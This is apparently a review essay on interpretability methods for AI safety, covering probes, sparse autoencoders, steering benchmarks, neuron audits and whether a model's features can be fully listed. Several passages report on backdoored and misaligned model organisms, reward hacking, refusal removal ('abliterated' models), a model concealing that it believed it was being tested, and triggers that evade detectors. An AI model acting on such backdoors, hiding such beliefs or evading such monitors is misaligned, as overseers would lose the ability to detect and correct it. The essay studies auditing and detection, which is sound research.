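The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on one latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and worked on further requests of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap.

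Some of the loss came from the dictionary itself. A probe's reading of an activation splits into two parts,

p · x = p · x̂ + p · (x − x̂)

where x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction. The second part is the probe's reading of the reconstruction error. It can matter a great deal even when the error is a small share of the variance, because harmful intent may account for very little of what varies in a layer. When the team trained ordinary probes on the reconstructions, these also did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations.

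Smith and colleagues responded by giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. Their result might not be due to a flaw in the dictionaries, though. People defined the category "harmful intent", and a model might instead represent weapons, fraud and self-harm separately. A dictionary that captured those separate representations accurately would still detect the broad category poorly until someone combined the right latents.

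### Scarce, noisy and unbalanced labels

Earlier reports had been more favourable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists several, including one in which latents helped researchers find and remove bias from a classifier, and one in which switching off latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches) when labels were scarce. Each of these reports studied a single example in detail, and some chose their baselines more rigorously than others.

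Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets under four conditions in which probes have trouble: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. They expected a list of interpretable concepts to help most in these conditions. But on average across datasets, probes on latents did worse than logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, in all four.

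A method that does poorly on average can still be valuable on a minority of tasks. To check for this, the team simulated a researcher who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps whichever does best on held-back examples. Adding latent probes to the options gave no consistent improvement. Latents did seem useful for spotting spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple baselines gave similar results once the team tried them.

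A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those the same team had published a few months earlier. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, because newer autoencoders reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity without a matching gain on tasks like these.

One objection in the discussion of the *Takeaways* post is that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, but a concept might correspond to a few latents at one depth and to none at another. A poorly chosen layer would hurt a probe on a few latents much more than an ordinary probe, which can combine weak signals from the whole layer. The objection is reasonable, but finding the right layer requires labels, and those labels are enough to train an ordinary probe.

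### Steering against a written instruction

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a multiple of some direction v to the residual stream h as the model generates text, replacing h with h + cv. The direction can come from a latent, a neuron or a set of labelled examples. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark that uses two of Google's Gemma models and 500 concepts. The concepts came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

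A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. Steering strong enough to turn the text into nonsense therefore scores zero, however often the concept appears.

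Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of about 0.9, while the latents averaged less than 0.2. The latents were also worse at detecting concepts. The latent for a concept ranked a text containing it above one without it about 70 per cent of the time. The difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text, perhaps the simplest supervised method, did so about 94 per cent of the time.

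When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using labelled examples instead of its description, the detection score rose to about 92 per cent, which suggests that the descriptions caused much of the problem with detection. Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering.

Linear probes, by contrast, were close to the best at detection and among the worst at steering. A probe may give weight to neurons that don't respond to the concept, to subtract interference from other features. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream then also changes those other features.

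The ranking of autoencoders remains in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, contrary to *AxBench*, that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Prompting also has a limit that *AxBench* doesn't test. It works only on a model that follows instructions, so someone who suspects a model of concealing something can't rely on asking it.

### Neurons chosen without training or labels

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on the same two tasks. For each property, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of when they fire, and J-lens readings of their outputs. The method used no trained dictionary or labelled text, though a language model had to describe the neurons once.

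The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that uses no labels. Neurons are therefore attractive mainly to someone who needs a detector immediately and has no examples to train one.

More surprisingly, pushing the model along a neuron's output vector steered it about as well as the trained methods in their comparison. But the trained directions in *AxBench* scored below prompting, so matching trained steering vectors doesn't make neurons the best way to control a model. The agent also had hundreds of thousands of output vectors to choose from, so it was likely to find one that roughly fit a common concept. That neuron's success is little evidence about the neurons the agent passed over.

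An anonymous, unreviewed project, *Neuron Persona Library*, avoided this selection by testing all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. It pushed each neuron up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7, for example, produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220, or 3.9 per cent, described the speaker as someone or something other than an AI.

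The strongest of these pushes added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual-stream vector at that layer, and the project reduced the strength only when the reply was incoherent. A neuron's normal contribution is one of many thousands that make up the stream, so the replies give some evidence about the direction a neuron writes in but very little about what it does at ordinary strength. A Claude model also assigned the labels with no human check, and 44 of 580 clear personas did not reappear when the project reran them in different batches.

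Larger groups of neurons can have strong effects at ordinary strengths. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5 per cent of a model's neurons as "safety neurons". Patching in the activations of these neurons alone restored more than 90 per cent of the model's safety performance without affecting its general ability. They could also help detect unsafe output before the model produced it. In a model the size of Qwen3-8B, though, 5 per cent would be about 22,000 neurons.

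### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Neurons are easier than dictionaries to compare before and after finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Finetuning changes the weights but keeps the architecture, so researchers can directly compare, for example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 in the two versions. Dictionaries trained separately on each version would differ partly because of their random seeds.

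Shone and Dunlap used this to look for hidden behaviours in "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately gave a flaw to test methods for finding it. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output on apparently unrelated subjects.

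By comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model, they found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that work from the weights, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger first. They also report that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This helps auditors, because descriptions written for the base model should remain mostly valid. They compared models in the same way to study "unlearning". The general lesson there, which Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) draws, is that a low score on a test of dangerous information doesn't prove that a model has forgotten it.

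The method needs a clean earlier version of the model for comparison. The developer has an earlier version, but it may already contain a flaw that arose in pretraining, which the comparison would then miss. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because the narrow training that creates them changes little else.

A user who downloads a modified model may have a harder time finding a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have the word "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the direction the model uses to refuse requests. The usual way of doing this alters the output vectors of neurons throughout the network, so a comparison with the original model would show many changes besides any backdoor.

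### What a good score says about superposition

Suppose harmful text shifts each of the 512 neurons in a layer by 0.2, up for some neurons and down for others. Other features make every neuron vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that reads one neuron and puts its threshold halfway between the two averages is right 54 per cent of the time. A probe can instead add up all 512 neurons, flipping the sign of those that shift down. The sum shifts by 102.4 and has a standard deviation of 22.6, so the probe is right almost 99 per cent of the time.

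The probe in this example would score the same whether its feature were one of 512 at right angles to each other or one of 4,096 in superposition, provided the interference were the same size. A high score shows that a linear read-out can recover the information from the layer. It doesn't show how many other features share the layer or whether any neuron has a usable label.

A good score for a single neuron is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the hypothetical citation neuron, it depends on which texts are in the test. For example, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests in English would not show that a neuron also responds to Korean.

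Steering is even less informative about mixed neurons, because adding a neuron's output vector ignores when the neuron normally fires. The "John" neuron can push a model towards "John" on any prompt, even if it normally fires on very mixed texts. The vector could even contain a second concept that the judge doesn't check for. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports a similar problem on a larger scale. The neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness require different activation patterns on the same neurons. The group is a good place to intervene on safety, but "safety" would be a poor label for its neurons.

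A latent can do worse than a probe on these tasks even if it matches something the model represents, because a task may use a human category that overlaps several latents. Moderate success also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries did nearly as well as fully trained ones on practical tests.

### When nobody knows what to look for

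All the tasks so far began with a known target. Safety work often does too, and trained probes have a clear advantage in such cases. According to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking (a model cheating to get a high score) as it happens.

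Labels require that somebody has thought of the problem and can produce examples of it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They first steered along a probe direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the method. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

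Researchers can use neurons and dictionaries without naming the problem first. In the discussion of the *Takeaways* post, one participant said the probing results were not very important for someone who wanted dictionaries only for unsupervised discovery. Tests of discovery are harder to design because the researchers know the answer and have to keep it from the auditor. Shone and Dunlap's audits of finetuned models come close to such a test.

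The strongest results of 2026 on this question come from a method that uses neither neurons nor a list of directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Nobody provides labels or says what the descriptions should be about.

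They tested the method on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents given the descriptions outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed its case studies with independent methods.

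That confirmation was necessary because the training rewards reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. The two copies could in principle agree on wording that helps rebuild the vector but misleads a human reader. Neuron descriptions are easier to check, since a researcher can switch the neuron off and see whether the predicted effect follows.

Demand for methods of this sort seems to be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards present-day safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Investigations of incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator starting on such a case has no labelled examples of the cause, because the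 investigation is meant to find that cause.

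## Can interpretability account for everything a model represents?

Showing that a model will never deceive its users requires a more complete search than finding the cause of one incident, because a single overlooked mechanism would make the claim false. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed an approach, now known as enumerative safety, for supporting such claims.

### The argument for a complete list

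Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model would never "deliberately deceive" or manipulate people. Behavioural tests can't provide this, since nobody can try every input. They proposed listing all the model's features and then making a statement that holds for each of them. An auditor reading a complete list would also come across problems nobody had thought of.

A model that knows about the world has to represent deception, if only to follow a detective story, so an auditor can't expect to rule out deceptive behavior by showing that the model has no feature for deception. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests a subtler claim, that none of the deception features takes part in certain circuits. To support that claim, the auditor would need to know how the features are connected as well as what they are.

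Behaviour can also depend on combinations of features. A layer with 4,096 features has 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion sets of three. Nobody can read these one by one, so an auditor would have to work out from the weights which combinations later layers respond to.

Superposition makes it hard even to list all of a model's features. Nobody knows how many there are, so an auditor who has found a million can't tell whether that is most of them or 1 per cent.

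Finding the features one at a time and removing each from the activations doesn't work under superposition either, because removing one direction damages every feature that overlaps with it. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, removing A leaves B and C pointing in opposite directions. If the directions were at right angles, removing one would leave the others intact, and the search would end when no dimensions remained.

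Accounting for everything a model represents is easier when the inputs are limited to certain kinds of text, but the result is less useful. The toy models often placed features that occur together at right angles, so a layer can look free of superposition on a narrow range of inputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that claims about safety need explanations that hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

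Which features belong on a complete list also depends on the decoder used to read the layer. Shi and colleagues count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and one decoder of a given type can recover each of them to within a set error. In the code that stores two sparse features in a single number, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly when they are sparse enough, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An auditor's decoder should be about as capable as the network, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder.

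### Rare concepts go missing first

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers checked whether their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for concepts such as chemical elements, cities and foods. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data and on the size of the dictionary. The chance was about even when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

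A latent for a concept that appears on a fraction p of tokens with strength s reduces the average squared error by about ps², so training assigns latents to common concepts first. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, covering concepts half as common takes twice as many latents. Covering rarer concepts also takes more data. OpenAI trained a dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times.

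A concept without its own latent may still be partly visible through other latents. For example, more general latents for London and local government could together represent a borough, so the 60 per cent figure probably understates how much the dictionary captures. But that combination might not distinguish one borough from another.

For safety, this is the wrong order for finding features. A backdoor may never be active in the text used to train a dictionary. In that case, a larger dictionary would not help, because it would have no examples of the backdoor to learn from.

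### Lost training compute

Researchers often measure what a dictionary misses by replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions and calculating

loss recovered = 1 − (L_dict − L_model) / (L_ablated − L_model)

where L_dict is the loss with the reconstructions, L_model the original loss, and L_ablated the loss when the activations are set to zero. Suppose these are 2.5, 2.0 and 12. The dictionary then recovers 95 per cent of the loss, but the baseline is very poor, as Bricken and colleagues said of their own figures.

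It is more informative to compare the model with a smaller one that has a loss of 2.5. If every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.25, the model with reconstructions performs like one trained with a hundredth of the compute. The dictionary therefore scores 1 per cent on this measure, compared with 95 per cent on the other.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that passing GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million latents gave performance equivalent to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Following a chain of latents through the model requires dictionaries at several layers, which would probably reduce performance further because each layer would receive the errors of the earlier ones.

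Neither the compute measure nor loss recovered gives the share of features a dictionary found, so this result doesn't mean that the dictionary found a tenth of GPT-4's features. Slightly wrong feature strengths on every token could produce much of the loss even if no feature were missing. A dictionary could also lack many rare features with little effect on the average loss. The compute measure is still a better guide to general performance than loss recovered.

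A formula in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows how slowly extra compute helps. For GPT-4's activations, the reconstruction error was approximately

error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. With C at one hundred-thousandth, the error is about 0.24. With as much compute as GPT-4 itself, it would be about 0.15. Halving the second term takes roughly 3,800 times as much compute, and the first term never shrinks.

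The formula was fitted to dictionaries trained with a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute, so it may not hold near C = 1. The constant could come from noise that contains no features, which wouldn't worry an auditor. It could also come from the limit on how many latents can be active or from structure that sums of a few directions can't capture, and either of those would.

### What the error contains

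If a dictionary reconstructs everything except a few missing features, its error is the sum of those features' directions, weighted by their strengths. A linear calculation on the original activations should predict much of that error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Linear regression predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its norm, or length.

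The half of the error that regression couldn't predict seems to differ in kind from the rest. It contained fewer features that the dictionary hadn't learned, and new dictionaries trained on it did worse. It still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions, so an auditor can't dismiss it as noise. A better method of choosing the latents' strengths reduced it very slightly. Using the output of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that some of this error comes from how dictionaries work at a single layer.

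Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same text as smaller ones. An auditor could use this, together with the predictable length of the error, to flag the tokens that a dictionary explains least completely. The flag wouldn't identify what the explanation left out, and it would miss features that contribute little to the activation's length.

The "dark matter" in their title is the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained. In *The Next Five Hurdles*, a July 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah credited the field with very significant progress on superposition. But he has also warned of a potentially worse problem, saying in a remark quoted by the newsletter Hyperdimensional that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

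A small reconstruction error doesn't show that every important feature has been found. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and appears on one token in a million. Leaving it out raises the average squared error by only 0.000001, which is too little to notice. If a million such features are missing, though, an average token contains one of them, and the average error rises by about 1. The measured error therefore limits only how much is missing in total.

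### Storing features and computing with them

Theory puts some limit on how many features an auditor might have to find. The width needed to store sparse features grows only with the logarithm of their number, so a layer could hold an enormous number if it only had to store them. But a network also has to compute new features from old ones, which takes more width because its weights have to specify which inputs each new feature depends on.

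The number of weights limits how many features a layer can compute. Suppose a layer receives 4,096 yes-or-no features, and each of its outputs should be active when a particular pair of them is present, such as "Korean text" and "citation". There are about 8.4 million pairs, so specifying the pair for one output takes 23 bits. A block with 512 neurons that reads from and writes to a 512-dimensional stream has 524,288 weights. At 16 bits each, they hold about 8.4 million bits, enough to specify the pairs for about 365,000 outputs. Doubling the width of both the block and the stream quadruples the number of weights, so this limit grows roughly with the square of the width, far more slowly than the number of features the stream can store.

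Adler and Shavit (2024) proved limits based on this kind of reasoning. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in a family with sparse yes-or-no inputs must be wider than a layer that only stores the tasks' outputs. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed what is achievable by constructing networks of width d that imitate sparse logical circuits about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 512 neurons, this would be roughly 11,600 features per layer if the constants are close to 1.

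These results are mildly encouraging, since a layer can't compute an unlimited number of unrelated features. But 365,000 features would still be over 700 per neuron, and that count applies to a layer that has to be able to compute any set of pairs. If the pairs in a particular network follow a pattern, the weights can specify them with fewer bits, so the layer could compute more. An auditor might then be able to describe the pattern instead of each feature.

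The limit also applies only to features that a layer computes. Features from earlier layers can pass through the residual stream, and later layers may use them without an auditor of that layer seeing where they came from.

### Whether a finite list of neurons is enough

Neurons seem to avoid most of these difficulties, since they leave no reconstruction error and their number is known. Someone auditing Qwen3-8B would know they had finished after 442,368 neurons.

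Listing every unit in a model doesn't identify everything those units represent. A model's weights are finite and known, but printing them doesn't explain the model. In the hypothetical layer where 512 neurons represent 4,096 features, each with a different pair of neurons, an auditor could accurately label every neuron and still not have a list of the features. A list of MLP neurons also leaves out the attention modules.

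The available labels don't cover every neuron either. About 18,000 to 35,000 of Qwen3-8B's poles remain unexplained if the share that Cammarata doesn't yet understand is the same as in Qwen3-32B. The labels for the rest mostly describe strong activations.

Cammarata expects the gaps to become easier to fill. In passages quoted by thezvi, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, in which each solved piece constrains the rest. If researchers know what a neuron's inputs mean, they can predict when it should fire, and a wrong label will produce wrong predictions. Larger models also learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He thinks a word like "deception" is a useful starting point, but that the mechanisms behind deceptive behaviour probably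 have a finer structure that researchers would discover only by looking. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what the field needs, but calls that claim "highly speculative".

The argument is convincing for wrong labels, but less clearly so for missing ones. A crossword solver can see which squares are still empty, whereas a list of labels has no visible gap where a feature encoded in weak activations or a combination of neurons is missing. The omission might show up as a failed prediction, when a neuron fires although the labels of its inputs imply that it shouldn't. To find such failures, researchers would have to predict activations across the whole network, including weak ones, from the labels alone. Tigges and colleagues simulated only one neuron at a time.

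Nanda's example of neurons for pointed objects and socks, reported by Hindustan Times, raises the same problem, since each label could be correct while the combination meant something harmful. Cammarata's possible answer is that a combination can matter only if something responds to it. If one later neuron fires when both are active, that neuron is also on the list, and its label should reveal what the combination does. He used a similar test to withdraw the car circuit in InceptionV1.

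This answer works when a single neuron responds to the combination. It fails if the response is spread thinly over hundreds of later neurons, none of which looks unusual. It also fails if no neuron responds to the combination and the contributions add up in the model's output, like those of the ten neurons in the earlier example that together produced a correct answer.

Shone and Dunlap's work on factual recall is some evidence for Cammarata's view, since the parts there usually gave some indication of what the whole did. An investigator could work with that, but a guarantee would require the parts to give such an indication every time, even for a combination that training had somehow made hard to recognise.

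Other researchers think the field is far from this point. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier.

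Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, because they may measure different things. Suppose researchers replaced every neuron in a model with a simulation based on its label, and the result performed like a model trained with one ten-thousandth of the compute. By that measure, they would understand 0.01 per cent of the model, even if nine in ten labels were correct. *Media Monitor* doesn't give the basis for Hilton's figure, so this is only one possible way to reconcile the two.

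### Weaker guarantees

An auditor can ask for less than a complete list of features. The least demanding option is to monitor a few chosen features, which needs only a reliable detector for each. Trained probes already detect harmful requests fairly well. This monitoring can provide evidence that the model isn't doing a particular thing the detector can recognise, but it doesn't cover problems nobody has anticipated.

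If a dictionary contains nearly all concepts above some frequency, an auditor can draw some conclusions about common behaviour even though rarer features are missing. This helps with a concern such as flattery, which would show up in a large share of conversations, but much less with a backdoor, which may depend on a rare feature.

Statistical bounds can show that deception is rare, but not that it never happens. If a detector with no misses finds no deception in N independent tokens, one can be 95 per cent confident that its frequency is below about 3/N. After a clean test on 10 billion tokens, a model that processes a trillion more could still deceive someone on about 300 of them. The bound also assumes that the tested text resembles what the model will see in use, and an attacker with a secret trigger would make sure that it doesn't.

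A worst-case bound would guarantee that whatever an explanation leaves out can't change the output by more than some amount, even on inputs chosen by an attacker. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing tools for this from renormalisation, a physics framework for describing a system at a coarser scale without tracking all its fine detail. A small dictionary might have one latent for scientists where a larger one has separate latents for Einstein and Turing. An auditor could safely use the coarser description if the detail it omits provably had little effect on the behaviour in question.

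Even a small omission from an explanation of an activation could have a large effect on the output. Suppose the omitted part never has a length above 0.1, and each of the 32 layers that follow can enlarge a difference by at most 1.5 times. The difference at the output could then be as large as about 43,000, which is too large a bound to rule anything out. If each layer enlarges it by at most 1.1 times, the worst case is about 2.1. A change of that size in the gap between two tokens' scores would still multiply the odds of one against the other by about eight.

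Real omissions would rarely grow this much, because they would have to point in the worst direction at every layer. A useful bound would need to rule out such growth, and Greenspan and colleagues hope that renormalisation can identify which details shrink and which grow as the description becomes coarser. They don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. Their paper sets out a research agenda, with diagnostics as a fallback where guarantees prove impossible. It doesn't yet offer a bound for any language model.
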